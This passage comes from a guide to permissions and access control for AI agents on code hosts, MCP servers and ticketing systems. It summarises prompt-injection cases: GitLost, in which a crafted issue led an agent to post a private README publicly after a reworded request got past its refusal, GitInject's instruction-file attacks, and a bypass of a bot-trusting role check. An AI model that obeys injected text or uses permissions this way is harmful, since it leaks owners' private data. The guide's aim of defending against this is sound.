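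Okta supports giving agents their own identities. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that Okta called for "first-class digital identities" in its response to a NIST consultation on agent security. Twilio, GoDaddy, Cloudflare, Ericsson and the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, also supported separate identities with their own credentials and fast revocation. Okta sells identity software and would benefit if every agent needed an entry in it. GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, proposed a domain-based naming service for agents. Their technical arguments may still be right, but support from these organizations is weak evidence that companies need a new product.

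NIST doesn't sell identity products, although it plans to build its example systems from commercial ones. In the February concept paper, Booth and colleagues left the question open. They asked how AI agents differ from other software agents, and whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task. The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST has since published a summary of the comments through its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies must now use for AI.)

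NIST's later statements combine parts of both positions. In its August post, which draws on the comments, NIST says agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates them, and expects to build these on existing standards. Biometric Update reports that the ten principles NIST published in October also treat each agent as distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten.

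A commenter from the vendor Hushmesh argued under the August post that agents working across several companies need a new cryptographic foundation, because each agent otherwise depends on the security of whichever company runs it. That dependence may matter when Norbury's agents start dealing with a customer's agents, but it matters much less for an agent that drafts replies from Norbury's own tickets.

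For a company in Norbury's position, what the target system can do with an account seems to matter more than what the account type is called. One service account per agent, with a named owner, a narrow role and the requesting user attached to each call, provides most of what supporters of a new account type want. An expensive agent identity adds little if the ticketing system treats it as another service account and ignores the user. Before buying one, Norbury should test whether its ticketing system can check the agent and Leila together and record both names.

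## Defining roles and tool permissions

Norbury's issue labeller now has its own service account. The next step is to decide what that account may do by filling in P(agent), the permission set introduced earlier.

### Deriving a role from a task

The labeller's job is to read each new public issue and mark it as a bug, a feature request, a question or a documentation problem. An administrator can turn that description into a role in four steps:

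1. List the operations. The easiest way is to do the job by hand for a dozen issues and write down every action.
2. Sort the operations into reading, creating, changing and deleting, and refuse any kind that doesn't appear.
3. Limit the objects that each operation may touch.
4. Check the result against a list of combinations that no single identity should hold.

For the labeller, this produces the following role:

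| Operation | Kind | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| List open issues that have no label | Read | Public repositories |
| Read an issue's title and first post | Read | Public repositories |
| List the available labels | Read | Public repositories |
| Add a label to an issue | Change | Public repositories; only "bug", "feature", "question" or "documentation" |
| Anything else | Any | Refused |

The role doesn't let the labeller remove labels, so staff have to correct its mistakes, but a stranger's text can't lead it to take "security" off a serious report. The labeller also doesn't read comments, because they would expose it to more text from outsiders and would rarely change the category. It can apply only four labels, none of which starts another automated job, such as a build.

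The second step only works if the software distinguishes between kinds of operation. The NSA reports that MCP implementations with authentication often have no role-based enforcement, such as separate permissions to create, read, update and delete. Some servers do offer this. In an example from Apollo GraphQL's *Authorization with Apollo MCP Server*, looking up a user requires the scope `user:read`, while deleting one requires both `user:write` and `admin`.

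The server must check on every call whether the agent may access the requested object, because the model fills in the issue number or repository name. Identifiers introduced under the July 2026 revision of MCP also need this check. The revision recommends that a server which needs to remember something between calls give the model an identifier to pass back later (Model Context Protocol, 2026). As the Agentic AI Foundation points out, having an identifier for a shopping cart doesn't prove that the agent may use that cart, so the server has to compare the identifier with the caller's identity each time.

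### Combinations that no identity should hold

Separation of duties means dividing a risky job so that no single identity can complete it. In an accounts department, for example, the person who adds a supplier shouldn't also approve payments to that supplier. Sandhu and colleagues handle this in RBAC with mutually exclusive roles. If M is a set of such roles and R(a) is the set of roles that agent *a* holds, the rule is:

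|R(a) ∩ M| ≤ 1

Norbury might put "write code" and "approve code" in one such set. It might put "use a role" and "edit roles" in another, because an agent that can edit its own role has no fixed limits. The same kind of rule can cover the lethal trifecta, except that an agent may have up to two of the three capabilities.

These rules should apply to the agent as a whole. Suppose its host application holds tokens for two service accounts, one that writes code and one that approves it. Each account satisfies the rules on its own, but the agent can use both accounts to write code and then approve it. R(a) must therefore include the roles of every account whose credentials the agent can use.

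A person's role in a change can matter too. If a developer asks an agent for a code change and then approves it herself, she has checked the agent's work, but no second person has checked her request. A company that requires two people to agree on a change still needs another reviewer.

Read and write permissions are often worth separating, even when neither is dangerous alone. In GitHub's agentic workflows, as the Agentic AI Foundation describes them, the agent's MCP server is read-only, and a separate job with its own permissions carries out any writes. An allowlist at the gateway also determines which tools the agent can see.

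### Hiding tools, refusing calls and limiting the account

Once Norbury has written the role, it can enforce the role in three places. The server or a proxy can leave forbidden tools out of the list the model receives, a gateway can refuse calls to them, or the code host can deny the labeller's account the permission.

| Method | What it blocks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the tool | The model picking the tool from its list | A call that names the tool anyway |
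| Refusing the call at a gateway | Any call through the gateway that breaks the policy | Requests that take another route |
| Limiting the account | Any forbidden request made with that account's credentials | Requests made with another account's credentials |

Hiding a tool is useful because the model is unlikely to call a tool whose name isn't in its input. But the name may still reach the model through other text or an out-of-date tool list. MCP clients can now store tool lists for as long as the server allows. An example in Model Context Protocol's *Caching* allows an hour, so a tool that Norbury removes from a role at noon could remain visible until one o'clock. The example also marks the list "public", which lets a shared proxy give one caller's list to another. A server that filters tools by role has to mark its lists "private".

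A gateway can catch calls to tools that are hidden or out of date. In *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, Metere (2026) describes software he built that lets an agent use only allowlisted tools on Google's Gmail server, such as those for searching threads and creating drafts. The software refuses calls to a tool for deleting everything, without sending any network traffic, even if Google's server offers that tool. This account is Metere's own, and he tested the software himself. He also notes that two servers can offer tools with the same name. An allowlist should therefore specify the server as well as the tool.

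The gateway also needs access to the information that the rule depends on. The tool name in the MCP headers is enough to block "close issue" but doesn't identify the repository a call would change. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server can now have selected arguments copied into headers as well. Otherwise, the gateway has to read the request body. The NSA advises caution with security proxies built for MCP, which it describes as limited and still maturing.

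The account's own permissions matter most when an agent has more than one route to a system. Suppose the gateway lets the labeller only read issues and add labels, but the account can also close issues. If the labeller can run code and read its own token, it can contact the code host directly. The gateway never receives that request, and the code host accepts it:

- through the gateway, the agent has P(account) ∩ P(gateway);
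- by the direct route, it has P(account);
- with both routes open, it has (P(account) ∩ P(gateway)) ∪ P(account) = P(account).

A single open route therefore cancels everything that the gateway takes away, so the account itself shouldn't be able to close issues.

The gateway is still useful where the target system's permissions are too broad. A code host may use one permission for both adding labels and closing issues, so Norbury can't use the code host alone to let the labeller do the first but not the second. The gateway can block requests to close issues, but only if Norbury also keeps the token away from the agent or blocks the agent's direct connection to the code host.

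### How well prompts and filters keep models to their tools

Some companies rely on the simpler method of telling the model in its prompt which tools it may use. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) compared this method with a filtering proxy. He built a collection of 507 tools based on services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, and labelled each tool with a domain such as payments or analytics. He wrote 200 tasks designed to get an agent to use a tool from a domain outside its role. For example, some tasks asked for the forbidden operation directly, and others claimed that the user had special authority.

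Each model faced the tasks under three conditions. It saw between 71 and 182 tools with no guidance, or the same tools with a prompt that listed the permitted ones and forbade the rest, or only the tools that the proxy let through. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool:

| Model | No guidance | Forbidden by the prompt | Filtered by the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
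| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The prompt helped, but how much depended heavily on the model. Claims of authority were especially effective against Claude Haiku 4.5, which chose a forbidden tool in 96% of those tasks without guidance and in 22% with the prompt. The proxy avoids this problem because it takes the agent's role from a signed token, which the conversation can't change.

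The rates for prompts probably overstate the risk in normal use, because the main test forced the models to choose a tool. In a further test, Uppala let them decline and gave them 100 requests that their permitted tools couldn't meet. With the prompt in place, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no tool call in 99% of these cases. All three models are also small or fairly old by the standards of late 2026. Even so, an administrator can't easily tell in advance how closely a given model will follow the list.

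The proxy's 0% follows from its design. The model can't choose a tool that isn't in its list, and the proxy checks each call again in case the model names an unlisted one anyway. More tasks or better models wouldn't change the result, as long as the proxy works and its policy is correct. Uppala's guarantee doesn't cover a stolen signing key, a malicious description in the tool collection, or a second agent with wider permissions that does the work instead.

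The 0% also doesn't measure how an agent uses the tools it is allowed to have. In the test where no permitted tool could do what the user asked, Llama 3.1 8B behind the proxy declined only 29% of the time and attempted some tool call the other 71%. Norbury's labeller could fail in a comparable way by putting "bug" on a question, and no tool filter would prevent that.

Delay is unlikely to be a reason to avoid a proxy. Uppala measured a median of 1.5 milliseconds for tool-list requests, with 5% taking more than 2.5 milliseconds. He ran everything on one machine, so a busy company network would add delay, but a model typically takes at least half a second to respond.

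### What MCP tells a client about its permissions

A filter would be easier to set up if the client and server could agree on a role when they connect. In May 2026, the NSA found that the November 2025 version of MCP had no way to exchange role permissions during connection, which made it hard to enforce or verify limits between tasks and services.

The July 2026 revision doesn't appear to fill this gap. It removed the opening exchange between client and server, and its list of changes includes no message for roles. Each request now carries the client's "capabilities", but these are the protocol features the client supports, not what it may do in the target system. Requests should also carry the client's name, but a gateway shouldn't grant permissions based on it because the client supplies the name itself.

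The nearest substitutes are scopes and filtered tool lists. A scope error lists what the refused operation needed, but not the client's other permissions. The Model Context Protocol no longer allows tool lists to differ between connections, but the proposal behind that change still treats them as dependent on the authenticated caller. Norbury's server can therefore show the labeller and the reply drafter different tools if they sign in under different identities.

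To know whether the labeller's role is in force, an administrator has to test it. A sensible test is to sign in as the labeller and try to close an issue, first through the gateway and then directly at the code host.

### Generating policies from source code

Writing a policy by hand for every MCP server takes time, and a company may not know what a server does on the machine where it runs. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) tries to generate these policies automatically. Its system is modeled on Android's app permissions. A file lists the general capabilities a server needs, such as reading files or making network connections, and a container blocks everything else.

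One language model reads the server's code and documentation five times, drafting a list each time, and a second model combines the drafts into the file. The researchers did this for 296 of the most popular MCP servers and report 80.9% accuracy.

That figure is based on far fewer than 296 servers. The researchers sent 96 of the lists to the servers' developers and got no reply for 74% of them. Developers accepted 17 of the lists (17.7% of the 96) as correct, and 17 out of 21 gives the reported figure. The developers who answered may also differ from those who didn't.

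In a second, more thorough check, two of the researchers read the code of 48 servers and wrote the lists themselves. The generated lists agreed with theirs on 787 of 816 decisions, or 96.4%, but the 29 disagreements were spread across 20 lists, so only 28 of the 48 matched completely. If Norbury used ten such servers, it should expect errors in about four of the generated lists.

In 23 of the 29 errors, the generated list left out a capability the server needed, so the container would block part of the server's normal work until somebody complained. In the other 6, the list included a capability the server didn't need, which could remain there for years. Most of the errors are therefore the safer kind, although an annoyed administrator may respond to a blocked server by allowing everything.

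The developers who replied reported no missing capabilities, while the researchers found 23. The two groups of servers overlapped only partly, but the difference suggests that a developer's quick approval is weak evidence that a list is complete.

A correct list can also permit a great deal. According to the generated lists, 83.1% of the servers make network connections and 74.1% read files, so at least 57% must do both. Such a server could read a private file and send it out unless someone also limits which folders it can read and which addresses it can contact. Bühler and colleagues leave those limits to the user, who approves them when the server runs. In their tests, the container stopped malicious servers from opening files or contacting addresses outside their policies, but it couldn't stop a server from misusing an address its policy allowed.

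A role should reflect what the task requires, which a server's source code doesn't show. A code host's server may have tools for merging code and deleting branches, and an accurate policy for that server would allow the network access those tools use, even though the labeller needs neither. The generated policy is useful for containing the server software, but Norbury still has to base the labeller's role on its job.

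### When there are more tasks than roles

The labeller suits RBAC because it does the same job every day. Coding agents are harder to fit to roles. Suppose Norbury has 40 repositories and wants agents to do four tasks in them: fix bugs, update dependencies, review changes and edit documentation. Each run needs permission for the operations of one task in one repository.

Four roles that each cover every repository would be easy to manage, but a run that edits one manual could change the documentation in all 40 repositories. Norbury also can't limit a run to fixing bugs in repository 7 by combining a "fix bugs" role with a "repository 7" role. Permissions from active roles add up, so the agent would be able to fix bugs everywhere and do anything in repository 7. A separate role for each combination requires 4 × 40 = 160 roles, and every new repository adds four more. Some products let an administrator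 define a role once and grant it on a chosen repository, which reduces the definitions to four but still leaves up to 160 grants to maintain.

Attribute-based access control (ABAC) decides each request by testing facts about the caller, the object and the operation. Norbury could write one rule for each task, and the rule for fixing bugs might be:

allow if run.task = "fix bugs" and operation ∈ {read code, create branch, propose change} and object.repository = run.repository

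Four rules of this form cover all 40 repositories, and a new repository requires no new rule. The values of `run.task` and `run.repository` have to come from a source the model can't influence. The host could set them when a person starts the job and sign them into the token. If the model could set them, text in an issue could change the task or send the agent to another repository.

ABAC makes it harder to see who has access. An administrator can look up who holds a permission in a role-based system, but with ABAC she has to work out the result for each combination of run and repository, and that result can change whenever someone edits an attribute. If a rule depends on a repository's "public" tag, anyone who can edit that tag can in effect grant access.

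Uppala's proxy shows a tool if any of its attributes is in the agent's permitted set (T ∩ A ≠ ∅, where T is the tool's attributes and A is the agent's permitted set). A tool labelled both "analytics" and "payments" would be available to an analytics agent. The stricter condition T ⊆ A would hide it, because the agent would need permission for every attribute. The tools in Uppala's benchmark seem to have had one attribute each, so his results don't show how often this would cause trouble.

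Roles are probably enough for Norbury's four current agents. ABAC becomes worth the extra work when the same tasks recur across many repositories, customers or projects.

### Tools with many permissions behind one name

Both roles and attribute rules rely on a tool's name to indicate what the tool does. "Add label" does this, but the name of a shell tool indicates much less because a shell runs any command. The same is true of tools that accept any database query or web address. A role that permits `run_command` permits everything that the operating system account behind it can do.

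Bühler and colleagues compared their own list of capabilities with Android's. Some MCP servers could make calls on a connected phone, and a generated list based on Android's permissions recorded this as phone access. But the servers made the calls by running commands on the computer, so the correct entry in the researchers' own system was the general permission to run commands, which doesn't distinguish making a phone call from deleting a folder.

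A gateway can inspect each command before it runs, but blocking dangerous commands by their wording is unreliable because there are many ways to write a command that deletes a file. An allowlist of complete commands is safer, but a company that writes one has more or less built a set of specific tools.

It is often simpler to build a separate tool for each task. Norbury's log reader could have a `search_logs` tool that accepts a service name, a time range and search text. The server can check each value, and no argument lets the agent delete a log or open another file. The disadvantage is that staff can ask only the questions the developer foresaw. An engineer investigating an unusual error may need to compare two logs in a way that `search_logs` doesn't support.

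If Norbury keeps the shell for such cases, the limits have to come from the environment it runs in. The NSA recommends strict resource and permission boundaries for shell commands, database queries and calls to outside services, along with operating system features that isolate each tool. Norbury could run the log reader's shell in a container under an account that can only read a copy of the logs. The agent could then run any command, but it could damage only its own temporary files.

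## Setting permissions on code hosts and build pipelines

Norbury now has to translate the labeller's role into settings on its code host, GitHub. Code hosts need extra care because most also run build pipelines, which are automated jobs that test, package and release code. GitHub's pipeline service, GitHub Actions, runs jobs defined in repository files called workflows, so an agent that can change code may also be able to change what the pipeline does.

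### Choosing a token

Software usually signs in to GitHub with one of four credentials. A classic personal token acts for the person who created it. A fine-grained personal token does too, but only in the repositories that person selects. An app is a software identity that administrators install on chosen repositories, and it signs in with short-lived installation tokens. GitHub creates a temporary token, `GITHUB_TOKEN`, for every build job.

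| Credential | Private repositories it can reach | Lifetime | Name in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic personal token | All that its owner can open, within its scopes | Until its expiry date, if it has one | The owner |
| Fine-grained personal token | The ones its owner names | Until its expiry date, if it has one | The owner |
| App installation token | The ones with the app installed, or fewer | One hour | The app's name, then `[bot]` |
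| Job token | The one the job runs in | Until the job ends | `github-actions[bot]` |

Only an app gives each agent its own name in the log. All build jobs appear under the job token's name, so an investigator has to look up the particular run to identify the agent.

The table covers only private repositories because the limits on public ones are looser. In *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access*, Haulos describes testing his own system for running coding agents. He gave an agent an app token limited to two repositories, and it still opened an issue in a third, which was public. GitHub lets any signed-in account, including an app, open issues in public repositories. An agent that can read only one private repository may therefore still be able to publish its contents. Personal tokens are worse, since some also let the agent create a new public repository.

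Anthropic's documentation for its GitHub action (a packaged step that a workflow can run) says the action's token "cannot access other repositories". Given Haulos's result, it seems safer to assume such statements cover only private content.

The job token is the best starting point for an agent that works in one repository, because it grants the least access and nobody has to store it. An agent that works across several repositories needs a different credential, for which GitHub's *Using at Scale in Organizations* recommends apps over personal tokens.

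### Rules that apply to every identity

GitHub can also attach rules to the code itself, which then apply whichever token the agent uses. Three of them are especially useful:

- A protected branch refuses direct changes. Norbury can protect `main`, the branch it releases from, so that every change has to arrive as a pull request.
- Required reviews block a pull request until a set number of people with write access have approved it. The account that opened it can't approve it.
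- An environment is a named target for deployment, such as "production". A job that uses it can be made to wait for a named reviewer, and it receives the environment's secrets only after approval.

A change to `main` therefore needs both an account with write permission and a pull request that satisfies the rules, provided the agent's account isn't on the bypass list. Norbury should also ensure that an agent's approval never counts as a required review. When an agent opens a pull request under its own name, GitHub may accept the approval of the developer who asked for the change, so such pull requests should need two approvals.

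Branch protection does not fully secure the build pipeline. Haulos points out that an agent that can push code may add a workflow or change what an existing one runs. That code then runs on a build machine with the repository's secrets and unrestricted network access, even if the change never reaches `main`. GitHub has a separate permission for editing workflow files, which few agents need. But an ordinary test script can also affect a build, so Norbury should keep its release keys in an environment that only jobs from `main` can use.

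According to a GitHub notice that Cloud Posse (2026) reposted, pull requests that build jobs create as `github-actions[bot]` can now start further build jobs, but only with a user's approval.

### How GitHub Agentic Workflows separates reading from writing

GitHub Agentic Workflows, a product for running agents in GitHub's pipeline, opened to public preview in June (GitHub, 2026). A developer describes a task, such as sorting issues, in a Markdown file, and a compiler turns the description into an ordinary Actions workflow.

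The product's security design starts from the problem that everything in an ordinary Actions job shares one machine. An agent there could read the credentials of every other program in the job. GitHub's *Under the hood*, published in March 2026, assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, and describes a run that goes roughly as follows:

1. The compiler fixes the permissions, the permitted outputs and the network rules before the agent starts.
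2. The agent starts in its own container, which holds no secrets. It can use the build machine's programs and files, but most of them are read-only and some folders appear empty.
3. The container's traffic to the internet passes through a firewall with an allowlist of destinations.
4. Requests to the language model go through a proxy, which holds the model key and adds it to each request.
5. Tool calls go through a gateway in another container. The gateway starts the MCP servers and is the only component with access to their credentials. Its GitHub server can only read.
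6. When the agent wants to change something, it calls a separate server that stores the proposed change. Nothing happens on GitHub yet.
7. After the agent has stopped, fixed code checks the stored changes. It drops any operation that the developer didn't permit, enforces a limit such as three pull requests per run, and removes secrets and unwanted web addresses. GitHub then carries out what remains.

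The firewall, the proxy, the gateway and the MCP servers each keep logs, so an investigator can reconstruct what the agent did.

This design protects well against credential theft, because an agent can't reveal a key it has never held. It also makes up for the code host's coarse permissions, because the final check can let through only labels.

The design doesn't set which repositories the agent may read. If the agent can read private text and the developer permits public comments, the agent is allowed to post that private text in a public comment. The checks are unlikely to stop the comment if it is within the limit and contains no secret or web address.

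### GitLost

In July 2026, Noma Labs, the research arm of an AI security company, demonstrated this kind of leak and named it GitLost. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) describes a workflow that started when somebody assigned an issue. An AI agent then read the issue and replied with a comment. The agent could also read the organization's other repositories, including private ones. The researchers wrote an issue that led it to post a private repository's README file (the introductory page) as a public comment.

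Each step used a permission that the workflow really had:

| Step | Permission | Reason it was valid |
|---|---|---|
| Read the issue | Read issues in the public repository | The workflow existed to answer issues |
| Read the private README | Read other repositories | The workflow's credential covered them |
| Post the comment | Comment on public issues | Comments were a permitted output |

Limiting the workflow's read access to the public repository would have prevented the leak. The workflow had one untrusted source and one outward channel, so under the earlier path count it had one path for each private repository it could read. With this limit it would have had none, whatever the issue contained and however the model responded. The built-in guardrails gave much weaker protection. According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo*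 (2026), the model refused the request at first but complied after a small change in wording.

People disagree about whether GitLost was a product flaw. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* treats it as one, while Expert Insights blames an over-permissioned workflow and a guardrail that the researchers could get around. The case for blaming the configuration is fairly strong, because GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that workflows can't read other repositories by default and that someone has to supply a personal token with access to them. Noma built the test in its own repositories, so it doesn't show how many companies have a similar set-up.

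But GitHub also promotes the feature for work across repositories, with the example of a team that turns merged product changes into pull requests for its documentation. A company that does this needs a credential for more than one repository, and may not notice when one workflow can both read private repositories and post publicly. Software can detect this combination from the settings alone, before any model runs. The user chose the broad credential, but it seems fair to expect the product to block the combination or at least warn about it.

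GitHub had changed a relevant default about four months earlier. Workflows in public repositories had automatically run in a "lockdown" mode that stopped their token from reaching private repositories, according to an earlier version of GitHub's documentation. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) of 18 March reports that a new version removed automatic lockdown and instead filtered the content the agent reads by how far GitHub trusts the content's author. In public repositories, the agent by default sees text from owners, members and collaborators, along with merged code and a few other trusted items, according to GitHub's page on this filter. By default, it may read any repository that the token can reach.

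The new default filters out outsiders' text instead of cutting off the agent's access to private data, as the old one did. Either would break the lethal trifecta, but the filter has to classify every item correctly. Within days, GitHub had to close a gap that had exempted workflows signed in as an app from the filter in public repositories, according to the *Weekly Update* (2026) of 23 March.

It isn't clear why the filter didn't remove Noma's issue. The researchers worked in their own organization, so GitHub may have counted the author as trusted. The workflow may also have used an older version or had the filter switched off.

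Five days after Noma's announcement, GitHub merged a code change, *feat* (2026), that adds to its controls on data moving from private to public repositories. It lets developers opt out of protections that otherwise apply by default. They can exempt particular servers, but the product's strict mode rejects a blanket exemption. The change doesn't mention GitLost, and the gateway's specification already included these protections, so it may not be a response. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported in July that GitHub's documentation still lacked a warning Noma had proposed about sharing keys between repositories.

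Norbury can avoid depending on these defaults by naming the permitted repositories itself. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that the filter settings can only narrow what the token allows. If the token covers one repository, a mistake in the filter can't expose any others.

The same fault, a single credential that could both read private repositories and write to public ones, had appeared in May 2025 in GitHub's official MCP server, the case Willison used to illustrate the trifecta. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner showed that a user only had to ask an agent to look at the issues in a public repository for the agent to open a public pull request revealing the names of the user's private repositories. Willison said at the time that he didn't know what the best fix was. BeyondMachines' *GitHub AI integration allows attackers to access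 private repository data* (2025), which credits the finding to Invariant Labs, recommended limiting the assistant to the repositories it needs. That would also have prevented GitLost.

### GitInject and files that arrive with a pull request

GitLost involved text in an issue. Pull requests carry an additional risk because they also bring files, some of which an agent's software may treat as settings. Several coding agents load a file of project instructions, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, when they start. If a job loads the version in an outsider's pull request, the agent receives the outsider's instructions as if they came from the project's owner.

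In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested eleven attacks on five workflows that used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. They ran real workflows in temporary GitHub repositories and inspected the results. Not every attack applied to every workflow, but 15 of the 23 combinations they tried succeeded. Each combination gave the same result in all five of its runs on GitHub.

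Across nine models, attacks through an instructions file succeeded in 14 of 18 cases, while attacks through the description of an issue or pull request succeeded in 4 of 30. These counts leave out attacks that only run up costs. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both of the file attacks they faced, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview resisted neither. Two of the file attacks also worked on GitLab and Hugging Face. A newer model may help, but the underlying mistake is that the job gives a file the owner's authority based on its name and location, without checking who wrote it.

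The researchers then measured several defences against nine attacks that arrive by pull request. They also checked whether five ordinary review tasks still worked.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks that worked | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Don't leave the job token in the copied repository | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
| Remove Markdown files from the copy | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
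| Combine the three measures above | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Accept only trusted authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |

The first measure is to add one line, `persist-credentials: false`, to GitHub's standard step for copying a repository onto the build machine. Without it, the step normally leaves the job token in a settings file on that machine, where the agent may be able to read it.

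In the result for advice-only agents, an attack counted as successful if it achieved its original goal, such as making the reviewer overlook a security bug. Removing permissions can still help, because an agent without merge permission can't merge the bad code by itself. It can still write a misleading review, which is a good reason not to count an agent's approval as one of the required reviews.

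Accepting input only from trusted authors stopped all nine attacks because all nine came from outsiders. It wouldn't help against a bad file that somebody had already merged, and it also shuts out the outsiders whose contributions the agent was meant to review.

Because the samples are small, the study is better evidence that the weakness exists across products than of how often an attack would succeed. Isbarov and colleagues acknowledge that an attack that fails five times in a row could still work up to 43% of the time. Each ordinary task also makes up a fifth of the usefulness score. Some results may be out of date because the researchers told the providers about the problems.

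It also shows why a company should test permissions in the real pipeline. The researchers compared their results with those of three simulators on 69 possible attack routes, 14 of which worked on GitHub. The best simulator found only 4 of the 14, and the other two found none, because they didn't reproduce details such as where the job token is stored.

Some suppliers have started to fix the file problem. OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* (2026) records a related flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code action, which loaded settings from a pull request. Version 1.0.74 restores the `.claude/` folder and `.mcp.json` from the branch the pull request would change, and outsiders can't edit that branch. Norbury should check that its tools do the same for instructions files.

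GitHub also plans to block the risky `pull_request_target` trigger by default in public repositories from 2 December 2026, with some exceptions. Workflows started by this trigger can give repository secrets to pull requests from outsiders' forks, while those started by `pull_request` don't. GitInject used `pull_request_target` for Google's agent so that the agent could work on outsiders' contributions.

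### A role check that trusted every app

Companies can also limit who can start an agent. Anthropic's Claude Code action was meant to run only for users with write access to the repository, so that strangers couldn't give instructions to an agent with powerful credentials. RyotaK found in *Poisoning Claude Code* (2026) that this check worked for people but not for software.

If *a* is the account that triggered the action and *r* is the repository, the check was in effect:

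start(a, r) = app(a) or write(a, r)

The action checked people's permissions but accepted any account whose name ended in `[bot]`. RyotaK suggests that this looked reasonable because repository administrators normally install apps. But anyone can create an app and install it on their own repository, and GitHub then lets it open issues in other people's public repositories. An app with no role at Norbury could therefore have passed a check meant for people with write access. The action should have required every account to have write access to the repository.

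The mistake mattered because Anthropic's app can write to code, issues, pull requests and workflow files by default. Anthropic also used the action in the action's own repository, so a successful attacker could have changed the software that other projects run. Only one of the action's two modes also checked that the account belonged to a person.

RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later by adding the second check to the mode that lacked it. Anthropic rated the reported vulnerabilities 7.8 out of 10 for severity. According to its current documentation, Anthropic's action refuses apps and bots by default, and an administrator can admit particular ones by name. This is stricter than checking write access because it also refuses apps that a company has properly installed. Norbury should list the apps it needs and avoid the option to admit every app.

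RyotaK also found a problem in Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues. The workflow let anyone start the agent and gave the job permission to write to issues. Anthropic's documentation described that permission as extremely limited, but it lets its holder edit issues written by other people. An attacker who obtained the job's token could change an issue after a trusted employee had opened it, and a check on the author would still pass. Anthropic responded by making the action ignore issues and comments edited after it was triggered.

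Such checks are hard to keep consistent. Sood, in *Claude Code Action Bug*, reports a later flaw in which version 1.0.185 took the account for its permission check from one event and the cut-off time for comments from another. Text added after the authorized event could therefore reach the agent. The check on who started the job and the check on what the agent reads have to refer to the same event to be reliable.

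RyotaK advises against letting people without write access start the Claude Code action, and says he has reported around 50 ways to get past Claude Code's permission system. That advice is hard to apply to an issue labeller, since most of the issues it sorts come from strangers. Norbury therefore needs a set-up in which strangers who influence the model gain nothing of value.

### Minimum permissions for the issue labeller

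GitHub Agentic Workflows suits the labeller because the agent never has write permission. Norbury can put a copy of the workflow in each public repository and use the job token instead of a separate service account. The labeller then has no distinct name in the log, but Norbury can see from each run's record which workflow acted, and has no long-lived key to guard.

The author filter has to be off, because its default would hide most new issues from the labeller. GitHub offers an intermediate level for sorting community issues, but that still excludes people with no previous connection to the project, who probably include many of Norbury's customers. At the lowest level, GitHub recommends that a person review the agent's output before it takes effect. Norbury can reasonably skip this review for four harmless labels, but not for comments.

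The choice of labels also needs care because GitHub lets a company name certain labels that mark an issue as trusted, so that agents elsewhere will read it despite the filter. If the labeller could apply one of those labels, a stranger could write an issue that leads the labeller to mark it as trusted for Norbury's other agents.

Costs need a limit too, because in the GitInject tests an attack that ran up the model bill got past every defence except the filter on authors, which the labeller can't use.

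| Setting | Minimum for the labeller |
|---|---|
| Credential | Job token; no personal token |
| Repositories | Only the public repository where the issue was opened, named explicitly |
| Access while the agent runs | Read issues and labels |
| Access after the agent stops | Write to issues, in a separate job with no model |
| Permitted change | Add one label to the issue that started the run |
| Permitted labels | "bug", "feature", "question", "documentation"; none that marks text as trusted |
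| Authors whose text it reads | Anyone |
| Accounts that can start it | Any person who opens an issue; no apps |
| Code, pull requests and workflow files | No write access |
| Shell and web tools | None |
| Secrets in the agent's container | None |
| Runs | A daily maximum and a spending limit on the model key |

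## Setting permissions on ticketing and chat systems

The issue labeller can only add one of four harmless labels to a public issue. Norbury's reply drafter and summary poster write free text, so the company also has to control who reads it. Suppose Norbury runs its support desk on Atlassian's Jira Service Management and uses Slack for chat.

Ticketing and chat systems differ from a code host in two ways. Outsiders write much of the content, since any customer can open a ticket and Norbury shares some chat channels with customers. Also, a message may go to one colleague, forty colleagues or a customer, and a single permission to comment often covers all three cases.

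### Projects, tools and comments in Jira

Jira groups tickets into projects, which Atlassian now also calls spaces. A project role gives its holders permissions within one project, so Norbury can keep customer, internal support and restricted security tickets in separate projects and give Leila a role in only the first two. An agent working for her through Atlassian's MCP server has the same limits, because every action through the server is restricted to what the signed-in user's permissions allow, according to Atlassian's *Authentication and authorization*.

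An administrator can also restrict the MCP server itself. Atlassian's *Supported tools* sorts the tools into groups, each of which an administrator can allow or block as a whole. The groups for deleting tickets and managing projects are off by default, but the writing groups are broad. `write_jira` covers commenting on tickets, creating them, editing them and changing their status. `write_confluence`, for Atlassian's wiki, covers everything from correcting a typo to changing who can read a page and giving it a public link.

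Norbury may want to filter individual tools at its gateway. The current version of Atlassian's server shows the model only the most common tools by name and runs many others through general tools such as `executeWrite`. A gateway that checks only the tool's name can't distinguish a call that adds a label from one that creates a public link. Atlassian offers companies with gateways an alternative address that lists every tool separately.

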